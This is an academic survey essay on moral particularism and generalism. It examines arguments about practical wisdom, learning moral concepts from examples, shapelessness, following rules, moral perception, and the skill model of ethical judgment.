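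McKeever and Ridge's main evidence for the checklist is a thought experiment about a wise person called Wanda, who visits an entirely alien culture. They think that if she had access to all the non-moral facts about it, she could tell which practices were right and which were wrong. They think the checklist explains how, since she would already know all the morally relevant features and principles. Dancy, by contrast, held that a good judge "gets it right case by case" because she has a broad range of sensitivities, and he thought there was nothing more to say. McKeever and Ridge object that this doesn't explain why sensitivities she acquired at home should work somewhere so different.

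### How far practical wisdom reaches

Wanda is evidence for the checklist only if practical wisdom extends to any completely new situation. McKeever and Ridge think particularists have to grant that it does because they are not moral sceptics. But as Schroeder points out, one can accept that people have some moral knowledge and still doubt that anyone could judge correctly in every new situation. He finds their appeal to fiction more persuasive, since readers do seem able to judge what characters do in invented societies. However, humans write these stories for human readers, and even very strange fictional worlds tend to be full of familiar motives.

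Leibowitz imagines a second judge, Wendy, who is as reliable as Wanda in familiar and similar surroundings and can justify her verdicts equally well. In a radically alien environment, however, Wendy cannot form any moral judgment. It would be odd to deny that she has practical wisdom just because she cannot judge there. If she has it, a theory that explains only what she can do is still a theory of practical wisdom.

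To show that a skill could explain this much, Leibowitz describes an off-road motorcyclist who learned to ride on certain kinds of terrain. We would expect her to manage slightly different terrain easily. On very unusual terrain, we would expect her to do better than an unskilled rider, and perhaps to learn faster, but she would need practice. Similarly, Wanda might need practice and information before she could judge an alien culture.

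A generalist could ask why the rider's skill carries over to new surfaces. Part of the answer is presumably that mud, sand and gravel all obey the same laws of mechanics. McKeever and Ridge plausibly claim that moral sensitivity and skill are likewise possible only if morality has enough of a pattern. But the rider doesn't need to understand the laws of mechanics or have a complete list of surfaces, so the comparison supports only the claim that regularities must exist.

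Leibowitz also doubts that Wanda would lack only non-moral facts. Even if a supercomputer told her the location and properties of every fundamental particle in the alien world, we would hardly expect her to work out from this what was right and wrong. McKeever and Ridge could reply that she would still lack ordinary non-moral knowledge, such as who was in pain. They would then have to say which descriptions of the culture she may start from. If her guide tells her that a ceremony humiliates its participants, he has already made much of the moral judgment for her.

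### Judging without a complete list

Few people, if any, have a complete set of moral principles. Leibowitz argues that if moral judgment worked by applying such a set, moral knowledge would be all or nothing, at least when it does not come from other people. A judge who uses the wrong principle does not know that her verdict is correct, even if it is. She may not know this even if she uses the right principle, if there are relevant features she never notices, because she would have used the same principle had one of them been present and made it the wrong one. So if people without a complete set know any verdicts first-hand, they must reach them in some other way, and wise people may just be better at it. It is also hard to explain how children could gradually acquire moral knowledge if they had none until their set was complete. By comparison, people can know that an act is dangerous without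 knowing everything that could make an act dangerous or safe.

McKeever and Ridge have a partial answer, since they require less of ordinary judges. In their view, a particular piece of moral knowledge presupposes only default principles, which are hedged, while practical wisdom presupposes the full set of exceptionless ones. A child could therefore start with a few hedged principles and learn more. But if hedged principles are enough for ordinary people, they may be enough for wise people too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes roughly this view to Väyrynen. A wise person might have more hedged principles and be better at recognising the exceptions.

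Schroeder also objects to the idea that someone judging an unfamiliar situation would need a finite list of the exceptions that can defeat a moral reason. Muddy boots in the hall are evidence that a man has come home, unless he owns two pairs, or a lodger borrowed them, or the dog dragged them in. Nobody could list every such exception. McKeever and Ridge themselves allow that anything can be a reason to believe anything, and that just about anything can defeat such a reason. Yet people know a great deal, and a good detective can solve a case unlike any she has seen. McKeever and Ridge respond that moral reasons have a different structure from reasons for belief. Schroeder thinks it is more natural to start by assuming that both kinds of reason work alike. Even if they do not, we would still need to explain why people can cope with endlessly varied defeaters when forming beliefs but not when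 making moral judgments.

According to the encyclopedia, Alan Thomas objects that the argument exaggerates what knowledge requires by assuming that a person must be able to rule out every possible defeater. Someone who sees a shop's lights on can know that it is open without having ruled out burglars. In *Another Particularism*, Thomas (2011) argues for particularism from the fact that new information can overturn a moral conclusion that was reasonable without it. He acknowledges that this seems to risk overwhelming decision-makers with complexity, and that a form of generalism can look like the best response. But a judge who doesn't have to rule out every defeater has less to keep track of, and may only need to notice those that are present or fairly likely. In an alien culture, though, Wanda would not know which defeaters were likely, so the generalist's demand is more reasonable there.

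Even a judge with a finite list has to decide which items to spend time on and when to stop checking. Thomas (2013), in *Why Practical Wisdom Cannot Be Principled*, takes up Adam Morton's view that part of intelligence is managing one's own limitations, and argues that principles could not regulate central aspects of such management. Leibowitz adds that the judge has to recognise that a situation calls for moral assessment before she consults her list. If she needed another list for that, she might need a further list to know when to consult that one, and so on without end.

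Star finds a similar difficulty in how people revise their principles. McKeever and Ridge want people to revise them when new considerations come up, but they are suspicious of Dancy's idea that a virtuous person brings to a new situation only a "contentless ability" to discern what matters. If people need such an ability to revise their principles, it is not clear why they could not also use it to judge cases. McKeever and Ridge could reply that higher-level principles guide the revision. But they accept that nobody can apply moral principles mechanically, so both sides rely to some extent on judgment that a list of principles cannot replace.

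### What an inference to the best explanation can establish

McKeever and Ridge, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, offer two replies there on the generalist's behalf. One is that the argument is about what would best explain the reliability of a person with "highly ideal" practical wisdom. They could then say that Wendy is wise but falls short of the ideal. But an inference to the best explanation has to start from something that actually happens, and although people sometimes judge new situations well, nobody has met a judge who is reliable in all of them. If the ideal judge is imaginary, the argument shows at most that *if* anyone could judge reliably everywhere, a finite set of principles would cover all of morality. A particularist can accept this and deny that anyone could. McKeever and Ridge say in their book that real people are often guided by "shockingly crude rules", such as a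 whistleblower's principle that deceiving people for profit is wrong.

Their other reply is that a wise person must have at least an implicit grasp of a principle but need not use it as a premise, just as people can reason by *modus ponens* without using it as a premise. This answers the complaint that they treat every judgment as a deduction. It also requires less of the wise person than their book, in which she could articulate every potential reason. But we can check whether someone's inferences conform to *modus ponens* because logicians have written it down. Nobody has written down the complete set of moral principles, and without that set or a criterion for implicit grasp, the claim that a wise person has internalised it is hard to test.

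Leibowitz objects more generally that McKeever and Ridge give no empirical evidence that wise people run through checklists, consciously or unconsciously, and that we cannot discover whether they do just by reflecting on the possibility of practical wisdom. McKeever and Ridge even say that their generalism is compatible with theories on which people classify things by comparing them with a typical example or with remembered instances, neither of which much resembles using a checklist. Leibowitz therefore considers a more charitable reading, on which the checklist is a "rational reconstruction" of the wise person's thinking and not a description of it. But then the checklist cannot explain how she actually reaches her verdicts, because an explanation has to be true. He adds that any model weaker than the full checklist would allow for explanations without exceptionless principles, and so would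 not threaten particularism.

He may be underestimating what a reconstruction could show. If someone wrote down a short set of principles and it then matched a wise person's verdicts in many new cases, this would be good evidence that she was responding to real regularities, however she reached those verdicts. But McKeever and Ridge have no such set to test. They argue only that one must exist, and their argument is only as strong as the case against its rivals.

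The fact that human brains are finite does not show that reliable moral judgment requires a complete set of principles. A wise person must reach her verdicts by some finite process, and a complete description of that process would predict what she would say about any case. But the description might be entirely about nerve cells. In that case it would not be a moral principle, because it would not mention the features that make acts right or wrong.

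The checklist and the motorcyclist's kind of skill lead to different predictions. If Wanda has the complete checklist, she should be as accurate abroad as at home once she knows the non-moral facts, and she should be able to say in advance what kinds of fact would change her mind. If she has a skill, she should become less accurate as her surroundings become stranger, and improve with practice. But to test this, researchers would have to find wise people, and Swartwood argues in *Can we measure practical wisdom?* that the measures social scientists now use do not capture what philosophers mean by practical wisdom. Researchers would also need to know the correct verdicts about the alien culture, and the best authority on those would be Wanda, the person they are testing.

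## Whether learning the word "right" from examples requires a common pattern

A child who has heard adults call a few hundred acts right or wrong soon applies both words to acts nobody has mentioned to her. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith (2000) argue that she could do this only if right acts followed a pattern of a kind that many particularists deny. They start with a judgment about a broken promise. It changes in the same three stages as the judgment about the driver, each time because of new descriptive information (information in non-moral terms). This raises the question of how anyone learns to respond to such information as competent judges do.

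### From examples to a principle

Their argument, with a sixth step that epistemic generalists would have to add, goes roughly like this:

1. People learn the word "right" from finitely many examples.
2. They can then apply it correctly to endlessly many new acts.
3. They could do this only if right acts had something in common that other acts lack, and learners latched on to it.
4. Descriptive terms are enough to state what right acts have in common.
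5. So there is a true general statement that all and only acts with a certain descriptive pattern are right.
6. So anyone who has learned the word "right" grasps this statement.

Tsu (2012) reports in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* that Jackson, Pettit and Smith think the argument holds for concepts of every kind. Nobody learns the word "game" by encountering every game, but after enough examples a person can tell whether a new activity is a game, or at least that it is a borderline case. They think this ability shows that she has picked up a pattern games share, even if the pattern is enormously complex.

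The argument is meant to establish a pattern that people can grasp, which supervenience alone could not do. If a child can learn the pattern from a few hundred examples, it cannot be an endless list of complete descriptions of worlds.

Someone can have full command of the word "right" and still often apply it incorrectly to new acts. A utilitarian and a Kantian, for example, may understand each other perfectly but disagree about thousands of acts. A child whose teachers approve of slavery will learn to use the word as they do. She picks up a pattern in the acts that her teachers call right, which may not be a pattern in the acts that are right. The argument therefore has to start from people who are morally competent, not just from people who know what the word means. Tsu mentions a related worry that experiments may show people to have only a mixed set of dispositions to make incoherent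 moral judgments. He replies that the experiments are open to interpretation, and that defenders of particularism in any case agree that people are competent.

The sixth step claims much more than the fifth. Suppose a girl can recognise her grandmother's handwriting on a new envelope. Something about the slant and spacing presumably distinguishes it from other people's, and an expert might be able to state what it is. It would be odd to conclude that the girl grasps the expert's statement just because she responds to the pattern. Similarly, a generalist has to show that the child's use of "right" comes from grasping a general statement, and not from a sensitivity that merely matches it. The statement also has to explain why the acts are right, or it is not a moral principle.

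### Shapelessness

Particularists who deny that right acts have a descriptive pattern often say that moral concepts are shapeless. Tsu defines this as the thesis that the acts to which a moral concept correctly applies have no natural (non-moral) property in common. The serious claim is that right acts share no descriptive property that other acts lack, apart from the endless disjunction of descriptions of right acts that supervenience guarantees. The restriction to properties that other acts lack is needed because every right act has an agent and happens at some time, which makes the thesis false if taken literally.

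Tsu explains why this claim attracts particularists. If all and only right acts maximised happiness, "maximising happiness is right" would be a true principle. So anyone who thinks that no principles link natural features to rightness has to deny that right acts share any such feature. Tsu says this gives particularists a motive for believing in shapelessness but does not justify the belief. He notes that Dancy does not accept this account of his particularism. Dancy holds that even if moral properties turned out to be natural properties, no pattern would connect them with other natural properties.

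The thesis has a weak form, that right acts *need not* have a descriptive pattern, and a strong form, that they *cannot* have one. Tsu attributes the weak form to McDowell, who wrote in a paper on rule-following that, however many items we list that a moral term applies to, "there may be no way" to group just those items in non-moral terms. Someone who had only the non-moral terms might then be unable to apply the moral term to new cases.

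The weak form contradicts Jackson, Pettit and Smith, who think people can be competent only if there is a pattern. But it is compatible with utilitarianism, because a utilitarian can admit that people might have learned a moral concept with no descriptive pattern and still hold that the concept they did learn has one. To show that there are no moral principles, a particularist has to show that right acts in fact lack a pattern. The strong form would guarantee this, but it is hard to see how anyone could prove the strong form. Tsu concludes that shapelessness remains a real possibility.

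The thesis also matters outside this debate. In *Shapelessness and the Thick*, Roberts (2011) discusses "thick" concepts such as cruelty and courage, which seem to describe and evaluate at once. She argues that anyone who thinks these concepts do not reduce to a description plus an evaluation is committed to shapelessness, and through it to holism and particularism. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, argues that general factors not specific to evaluation can explain shapelessness. The word "heavy" may illustrate this. A heavy newborn weighs less than a light sofa, so no range of weights contains all and only the things correctly called heavy. Physics can still account for heaviness, because the rule is simple once we know what we are comparing the thing with. If "right" is shapeless for a similar reason, its shapelessness does little to support particularism.

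### Games and jade

Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that games have no feature common to all of them, only overlapping similarities, which he called family resemblances. Suppose chess and draughts share one feature, draughts and tennis share another, and tennis and golf share a third, but no feature belongs to all four. If "right" works like this, right acts may have no common feature either.

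Jackson, Pettit and Smith do not dispute family resemblances, but reply that all four games still share a disjunctive property, that of having the first feature or the second or the third. A critic may find this trivial, since the games also share the property of being chess or draughts or tennis or golf, which Wittgenstein would never have denied. Tsu thinks a charitable reader should distinguish a disjunction of features from a mere list of the games. The distinction matters for learning because a newly invented fifth game would not be on the list but may well have one of the features.

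The disjunction also has to exclude everything that is not a game. Competition may be one of the features that link games, but lawsuits and wars involve it too. We would have to replace competition with something narrower, and perhaps narrow that further. According to Tsu, hardly anyone has tried to produce a convincing disjunction for "game", and Jackson, Pettit and Smith have not.

The philosopher Jay Garfield argues that, given the limits of human minds, any pattern that people learn would have to be short and clear, so it is puzzling that nobody has stated it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about knowledge, truth and probability. Brilliant philosophers have spent their lives looking for the exact conditions under which these concepts apply, and one plausible explanation of their failure is that no such conditions exist. These failures are good evidence against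 short definitions but weaker evidence against complex patterns, because people recognise faces and grammatical sentences without being able to describe what they respond to. But a very complex pattern is less likely to be one that a person could grasp or that would explain why acts are right, which is a problem for generalists who rely on complexity.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith also appeal to what they consider a platitude, that "predicates apply because of how things are". They argue that if right acts had nothing in common descriptively, people who use the word "right" would be responding to "a mess", and it would be incredible that they apply it so consistently. Tsu answers that people consistently apply the word "jade" to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, although they differ in structure, chemistry and sometimes colour.

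This example may help generalists more than Tsu intends. "Jade is jadeite or nephrite" is a short, true statement that anyone can learn. Tsu dismisses the disjunction as trivial, and adds that a generalist would gain nothing by proving that all acts of stealing and killing are either stealing or killing. But if *all and only* wrong acts were acts of stealing or killing, two exceptionless principles would cover all wrong acts, which is more than most generalists hope for. By Tsu's own distinction, "stealing or killing" is a disjunction of kinds, not a mere list of instances. To illustrate shapelessness, he needs a concept that people apply consistently even though no manageable disjunction of kinds fits it.

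He is more convincing when he asks what standard of similarity Jackson, Pettit and Smith have in mind. Jadeite and nephrite are alike by some standards and unlike by others, so the charge that right acts share no pattern means little until someone specifies a standard. But the shapelessness thesis also needs a standard, because anyone who says that right acts have nothing relevant in common has to say what would count as having something in common.

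### What learners pick up

Dancy (1999), in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?*, answers the charge that an extreme particularist cannot explain how people acquire moral concepts. The argument behind the charge is that people acquire these concepts from instances, so the instances must be similar in ways that only a generalist can accept. Dancy argues that this inference is unsound, and he may be right. A child may notice that warning a stranger about ice and owning up to a broken window are alike, because both involve telling someone something they need to know. The likeness may help her with a third case even if telling people what they need to know does not always count in favour of an act.

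Dancy points to neural networks, which can learn to sort examples without being given a rule, and to the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's work on prototypes. Tsu explains that Rosch's subjects identified robins as birds faster than they did penguins. On Rosch's theory, people learn a concept from properties of its typical members, which atypical members may lack. If everyone learned the concept of a bird from one property that all birds share, there would be no obvious reason for penguins to take longer.

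But the subjects did identify penguins as birds, and penguins, like robins and unlike bats, descend from the first birds. Response times are evidence about how people recognise members of a kind, not about whether the members share anything. A generalist can also treat similarity to a prototype as a pattern, such as being similar to a robin to at least a certain degree. If the features that count towards similarity have fixed weights, this pattern is a finite descriptive rule. A holist will say that in morality the weights change from case to case, and a generalist will ask whether they change regularly.

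Tsu takes another objection from the philosopher John Horty, who studies reasoning with defaults. Someone who knows what birds are and hears that Tweety is a bird will infer that Tweety flies, but will withdraw the conclusion on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. On this account, competence with the concept "bird" means knowing defaults such as "birds fly" and what defeats them. Jackson, Pettit and Smith cannot reply that the common pattern is itself only a default, because some birds would then lack it, which Tsu says would concede shapelessness.

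He is right that they were not looking for defaults. But a moral default, such as "breaking a promise is wrong, unless something defeats this", is a hedged principle. If people learn "right" by learning defaults, they grasp moral principles, and a modest form of epistemic generalism is true.

That consequence would not suit Sukristiono, whose book *Debunking Moral Generalism* (2025) defends particularism. He uses "codification" for any generalization that links descriptions of acts to their moral status, including Ross's prima facie duties and hedged principles. McDowell uses the word more narrowly, for principles from which people could deduce what to do, and Sukristiono thinks it is a disadvantage that this use leaves out Ross's duties and hedged principles. On Sukristiono's definition, a child who learns moral defaults has learned a codification, so a particularist needs another account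 of what she learns. His own account of moral upbringing draws on Dancy and McDowell and gives a role to emotion and the humanities.

Sukristiono also argues that the "moral landscape" is not flat and that particularism is true anyway. Particularism may seem to flatten the landscape because, if any feature could matter in some context, lying would have no more moral importance than the colour of a person's shoelaces. A child could hardly learn from examples if every feature were equally likely to matter next time.

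### Patterns that only a moral concept reveals

Perhaps right acts do have something in common, but only people who already have the moral concept can see it. Tsu gives the example of an elderly man who puts on a colourful costume and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer would regard this as filial piety. A foreigner might watch several such performances and notice what they had in common, but still have no idea why anyone called them pious. On McDowell's view, the foreigner lacks the locals' "form of life", Wittgenstein's term for the shared interests, feelings and reactions that underlie their use of words. The locals' response to pious acts may then be what unites them, rather than anything in the acts themselves.

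Tsu allows that Jackson, Pettit and Smith could accept most of this. They could say that a newcomer may have to live among the locals before he can see the pattern, but that it may have been there all along. Tsu replies that they claim there *has* to be a pattern, and that the possibility of McDowell's account is a reason to doubt this.

Generalists can add that if the locals agree about new acts, those acts at least share the property of producing a certain response in people like them. A psychologist might be able to describe in non-moral terms which acts produce that response. That would be a descriptive pattern, but it might not be a moral principle, because an act's tendency to produce the response may not be what makes it pious.

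Generalists can also say that an evaluative pattern is still a pattern. Suppose all and only right acts show proper respect for others, and nobody can say what proper respect is without using evaluative terms. "Acts that show proper respect are right" would still be a general statement, and it might explain why those acts are right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts statements like "if an act is just then it is morally permissible" as principles, and reports that particularists disagree about them. David McNaughton and Piers Rawling accept that an act's being just is a reason in its favour, while Dancy rejects even principles that link one moral concept to another.

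However, an evaluative pattern does not explain how a child learns "right" from scratch. She has to learn "respect" from examples too, and if instances of respect share no descriptive pattern, we still need to explain how she learns that word. McDowell can answer that training enables her to perceive evaluative features directly. A generalist who gives the same answer accepts much of McDowell's view of moral learning.

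Jackson, Pettit and Smith have a further objection to what they call "restricted particularism", a view that their argument from supervenience does not affect. They say that it conflicts with how people argue about controversial issues, where claims about similarity are central. For example, people ask defenders of abortion why they oppose infanticide, and ask those who condemn contraception as unnatural why they do not condemn spectacles. Lopez de Sa (2008), in *Defending "Restricted Particularism" from Jackson, Pettit & Smith*, argues that the view can accommodate the central role of similarity in moral argument. The two examples do not require much generality in any case, because each is a request for a relevant difference between two kinds of act, and a person can supply one without knowing of any pattern common to all right acts.

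### Continuing a series

Two decades before this exchange, McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, called it a prejudice to think that people can go on "in the same way" only if a universal principle guides them. He argued against it with an example from Wittgenstein. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2, and the pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8. After 1000 he writes 1004 and 1008, and nobody can persuade him that he has made a mistake. Everything he had written and said until then was compatible both with the continuation we expected and with the one he gave.

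We have only finite evidence that a pupil's mind contains a mechanism for "add 2", yet we tend to think of his understanding as just such a mechanism, one that reliably produces the right number at each of endlessly many steps. Looking inward can't show him that he has it, because even a pupil who later goes wrong could have said beforehand that he knew he would not.

McDowell does not want to undermine our confidence that the next pupil will write 1002. He argues that the supposed mechanism does nothing to support that confidence, since the evidence no more reveals the mechanism than it reveals her future steps. He allows that a theory of the pupil's physiology might predict which numbers she will write. But we also expect her to see 1002 as the way to go on, and not to feel that some habit has taken over from her reason.

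McDowell thinks our confidence that people will keep applying a word in the same way rests on what Stanley Cavell described as shared interests, feelings and senses of "what is similar to what else". The thought that nothing else keeps our usage consistent causes a kind of vertigo, and McDowell thinks people invent a psychological mechanism to escape it.

McDowell applies this to moral disagreements that argument fails to resolve, in which someone ends up saying "You simply aren't seeing it". According to the prejudice, either she could in principle state a universal formula that would prove her right, or she is not applying a concept correctly and is merely deciding what to say. McDowell rejects both options. Even a proof depends on a shared sense of what counts as doing the same thing, so an openly acknowledged appeal to that sense can also be an appeal to reason.

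McDowell describes how people learn such concepts. A teacher shows a pupil what to do in a few cases and says a little about why, and the pupil goes on to new cases without further help. He finds this remarkable, but thinks it is no less remarkable if we suppose that she has extracted a universal formula, because we then have to explain how she made the "leap of divination" to the right formula. He prefers to say that, given a common human nature and a shared form of life, this sort of teaching changes which similarities she is sensitive to.

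Generalists can reply that puzzles about following rules arise for every concept. Few people conclude from Wittgenstein's example that there is no rule for adding 2, or that pupils do not grasp it. If the puzzles are no worse for moral principles than for arithmetic, they do not threaten generalism. McDowell agrees about arithmetic, and explains what a pupil writes next by her knowledge of the rule and of where she is in the series. He thinks arithmetic depends on shared reactions just as much as ethics does, only less obviously. The one difference he notes is that mathematics has no hard cases.

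The rule-following argument removes only one reason for insisting that there must be moral principles, that nobody could be consistent without them. It cannot show that there are no such principles. McDowell bases that conclusion on a separate claim, that however carefully someone drew up a moral code, applying it mechanically would strike her as wrong in some cases. He says this should be plausible "to an unprejudiced eye" and cites Aristotle in support.

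McDowell's rule-following argument is a weaker objection to Jackson, Pettit and Smith than to the view that learners have a formula in mind. They claim that right acts have something in common, and a pupil who is adding 2 and writes 1002 after 1000 is following a real pattern. McDowell can reply that the pattern alone does not explain why she continues this way, because endlessly many other patterns fit the numbers she has seen. The acts a child hears adults call right also fit endlessly many patterns, so something about the child must lead her to favour one of them. Learning theorists call this an inductive bias, and McDowell attributes it to human nature and a shared form of life.

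He denies that these could save generalists from the leap of divination, but it is not clear why they couldn't. If a common nature leads pupils to find the same acts similar, it may also lead them to the same formula without guesswork, much as most people who see 2, 4, 6, 8 think at once of adding 2. The fact that children learn "right" from a few examples is therefore not evidence about whether they acquire a sensitivity or a principle.

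## Moral perception and trained sensitivity as alternatives to principles

Particularists who think that a moral upbringing gives people a sensitivity rather than a grasp of principles have to say what the sensitivity is and how it yields knowledge. McDowell's example is kindness. Suppose a dinner guest goes quiet when the talk turns to divorce, and the man next to her changes the subject. If he did this out of kindness, he did it because the situation called for it, so he must have been aware that it did. McDowell counts such awareness as knowledge when it is reliable, and he calls the sensitivity behind it "a sort of perceptual capacity". The man need not think of his act as kind, but he is not acting on blind instinct. *Perception as Input and as Reason for Action* (2020) quotes a passage in which McDowell contrasts the kind person with a lioness defending her cubs, who does act on blind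 instinct and whom we call courageous only by courtesy.

Dancy's good judge has a broad range of sensitivities, so she notices everything relevant and which way it counts. He called her ability "contentless" to contrast her with someone who arrives with a list of duties like Ross's. She may still know a great deal, such as what promises are, what hurts people and how earlier cases turned out. Her ability is contentless only in that it does not consist in believing general moral truths. Dancy thought that people acquire this ability through their upbringing, and that it is probably too late for adults who lack it to acquire it.

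When particularists say that a good person "sees" what to do, they may be making any of three claims:

- Wrongness can figure in perceptual experience, as the colour of a door can.
- People with good moral judgment reach verdicts without consulting principles.
- Their ability to judge contains no principles, not even ones they are unaware of.

"The children was late" looks wrong to a fluent reader at a glance. If linguists are right that she tacitly knows the rule it breaks, her ability contains a rule that she neither consults nor notices. Moral perception might work the same way, so a particularist who wants to show that moral competence doesn't require even a tacit grasp of principles has to argue that the ability contains no principles, not just that people don't consult them.

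### Seeing that an act is wrong

Audi (2015), in *Moral Perception Defended*, argues that people perceive wrongness. He distinguishes this from seeing an act that happens to be wrong, which even a dog can do. Someone who watches a man slash a car's tyres sees the slashing directly. She sees that he is wronging somebody only by seeing the slashing, and only if she knows the car belongs to someone else and understands something of what it means to destroy other people's property. Audi thinks her sense of the wrong is then part of her experience, not a conclusion she draws from it. He compares this to seeing that a man is furious by seeing his red face and hearing him scream.

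Audi combines moral perception with principles. He holds that we can know a priori that certain features of acts, such as being a killing, count against them, and he uses this connection to explain why moral perception is reliable. But the perceiver need not believe in the connection. A child who sees a stabbing may have good grounds for thinking that the attacker is doing wrong before she has any general belief about stabbings. An even younger child, with no moral concepts, may be disturbed to see someone give medicine to a feverish boy but not to an equally feverish girl. So Audi is a generalist about what makes acts wrong, but he requires little more of the child than a particularist would.

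Väyrynen, in *Doubts about Moral Perception*, thinks that habit explains such experiences better than the perception of wrongness does. On his view, what people see and hear combines with their moral beliefs and training to trigger an implicit inference, which may happen so readily that it feels immediate. Audi agrees that a belief can rest on another belief without conscious reasoning. He replies that having the premises for an inference is different from making it, and that people can reach a conclusion directly even when they could also have inferred it. Both philosophers can therefore accept that the tyre-slashing immediately strikes the onlooker as wrong, but they disagree about what produces that reaction.

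### Whether moral perception depends on prior moral knowledge

Even if people perceive wrongness, they may be able to do so only because they already know something about what makes acts wrong. Faraci argues for this roughly as follows:

1. People perceive moral properties by way of experiencing non-moral ones.
2. If someone perceives one thing by way of experiencing a different thing, she gains knowledge only if she already knows of some relation between the two.
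3. So people gain moral knowledge by perception only if they already know of some relation between moral and non-moral properties.

He illustrates the second premise with a couple, Norm and Vera, who are driving when a bus cuts them off. Norm sees that Vera is angry by seeing her scowl. Assuming he cannot read her mind, seeing the scowl gives him knowledge of her anger only if he knows that scowling and anger go together.

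To support the first premise, Faraci uses Harman's example of someone who comes across children setting a cat on fire. Supervenience makes it impossible to remove the wrongness and leave everything else the same. But one could replace the cat with an animatronic one and the flames with a hologram. An onlooker who was fooled would still seem to see something wrong, although nobody was doing wrong. Faraci thinks the best explanation is that her perception of wrongness depends on how the scene's non-moral features appear to her.

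He then asks how she knows that burning cats is wrong. If she learned it by noticing that wrongness and cat-burning go together, she must already have perceived wrongness on those occasions, which required knowing some other connection, such as that causing suffering is wrong. The same question arises about that connection. Faraci concludes that people must know the most fundamental connections in some way other than by perception. Williamson's regress went the other way, from principles back to the ability to apply "wrong" to cases. If both arguments are sound, moral knowledge has to start from an ability, rather than from beliefs in principles or perceptions of wrongness.

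The background knowledge may also be modest. Many people scowl because the sun is in their eyes, so what Norm knows about scowls has exceptions. Faraci says that the trouble his argument causes for particularists depends on whether they reject the kind of principles it requires. If the onlooker needs to know only that suffering counts against an act, a contributory principle would be enough. That would not help McKeever and Ridge show that she needs exceptionless principles, but it would make epistemic particularism false.

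In *Moral Perception without (Prior) Moral Knowledge* (2018), Werner replies that moral perception probably does not require background knowledge in a strong sense. It does require background knowledge in a weaker sense, but people could have acquired this through perception. In *Moral Perception and the Reliability Challenge*, Faraci quotes Werner's main example. Werner can easily tell a piano from an acoustic guitar by ear, but he has no beliefs about the differences in tone and timbre that enable him to do it. His auditory system reliably gets from tone and timbre to the type of instrument without his believing anything about how they are related. A person's perceptual system might get from the look of a burning cat to wrongness in the same way.

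Faraci largely accepts this, but asks why such a system should be reliable. He imagines Sam, who believes that burning cats is wrong and infers that a particular cat burning is wrong, and Diane, whose perceptual system makes the same step without any such belief. If both merely absorbed the step from their culture, and this prevents Sam from having knowledge, it would be odd if Diane had knowledge just because she was unaware of making the step. The reliability is less mysterious with chairs, since people learn what counts as a chair by dealing with chairs and being corrected. Faraci thinks only philosophers who define moral terms in non-moral ones can explain so simply how people reliably perceive wrongness.

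Werner (2023), in *Toward a Perceptual Solution to Epistemological Objections to Nonnaturalism*, suggests that badness itself may help to determine what our experiences of badness represent, which would connect those experiences with the facts. He admits that this depends on unsettled questions about how representations get their content. But people who claim to know principles a priori also have to explain why they are reliable, so the need for an explanation doesn't favour generalists. Werner's reply helps particularists more, since it shows that a person could perceive wrongness without believing a principle. It leaves open whether the hidden state that connects burning cats with wrongness is itself a tacit grasp of a principle.

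### Imagined and future acts

People make many moral judgments about things they cannot perceive. The driver with the box of medicine is invented, so nobody has ever seen him. Someone who wonders whether to report a friend's fraud is considering an act that does not yet exist. Audi accepts that some wrongs, such as plagiarism, may be imperceptible even while they are happening. McDowell has a partial answer, because his kind person perceives a demand in her present situation rather than the future act that would meet it. Audi similarly allows that someone who sees a forest fire approaching a child may see that she must help. Neither answer explains how people judge invented cases like the driver's.

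Tsu (2020), in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, uses "moral perception" broadly enough to include a rational capacity to grasp moral properties, like the capacity to grasp mathematical ones. In this sense, "perception" means little more than knowing something without working it out.

Dancy changed his account instead. He had urged people to look "really closely" at each case. Smith (2006) warns in *Particularism, Perception and Judgement* that this advice can suggest that the present case supplies everything a judge needs, even if she has never learned to think about reasons. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), Dancy holds that we recognise reasons by judgment, not by the senses. He compares this to judging similarity. Suppose two architects have each designed a house and a block of flats, and we want to know whether the two houses are more alike than the two blocks. We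 have to look at the buildings or learn about them in some other way. But even a complete list of their similarities would not answer the question, because some similarities are more telling than others, and Dancy thinks there is no method for deciding which.

This account applies to imagined acts as easily as to real ones, just as people can compare buildings they know only from drawings. It also requires the earlier training. Smith considers the objection that, if good judgment depends on knowing which conditions favour it, someone could write those conditions down as principles. That is probably true, but a principle such as "do not judge people when you are angry with them" is about how to judge and does not explain why any act is wrong.

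### From rules to fluent judgment

The idea of skill helps explain how people come to judge well. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, described how adults acquire skills. A novice driver follows rules based on things anyone can recognise, such as a rule to change into second gear at ten miles an hour. An advanced beginner also responds to things nobody has defined for him, such as the sound of the engine. A competent driver has too much information to attend to, so he chooses a goal and concentrates on what is relevant to it. A proficient driver senses on a wet bend that he is going too fast, then works out whether to brake. An expert senses this too, but adjusts his speed without having to work out what to do.

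The Dreyfus brothers thought that ethical learning follows a similar course. A child may start with a rule against lying, learn from experience when the truth would be cruel, and eventually respond well without thinking about the rule. The brothers also reported a chess demonstration in which Julio Kaplan, an international master, had to add numbers he heard at about one a second while playing at five seconds a move. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master.

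The skill model explains some things that appealing to a perceptual capacity does not. It describes how practice changes a person, and why rules help beginners even if experts no longer consult them. It covers knowing how to break bad news as well as knowing that one should. It also deals easily with acts that are not present to be seen, because a chess player can assess a position she is only imagining, several moves ahead.

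But on this model the learner starts with rules, which particularists may find awkward. Principles could then be necessary for becoming a good judge even if a good judge never uses them. The Dreyfus brothers believed that experts leave the rules behind, but practice might instead make the rules automatic and more refined. Kaplan's games are not enough to settle this. They suggest that he did not need to reason consciously about his moves, since the adding kept his conscious attention busy, but they provide little evidence about his unconscious processing.

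Ethics also differs from chess in how learners discover their mistakes. A chess player who keeps choosing bad moves loses. According to the Dreyfus brothers, a learner in ethics needs to feel satisfaction or regret as her society considers appropriate. A slaveholder's son could meet that condition and become a fluent judge of how to treat slaves. In reply to a similar worry, Tsu rightly says that culture can shape people's rules as much as their sensitivities. But a stated rule is easier to criticise, because a stranger can ask for the reasons behind it.

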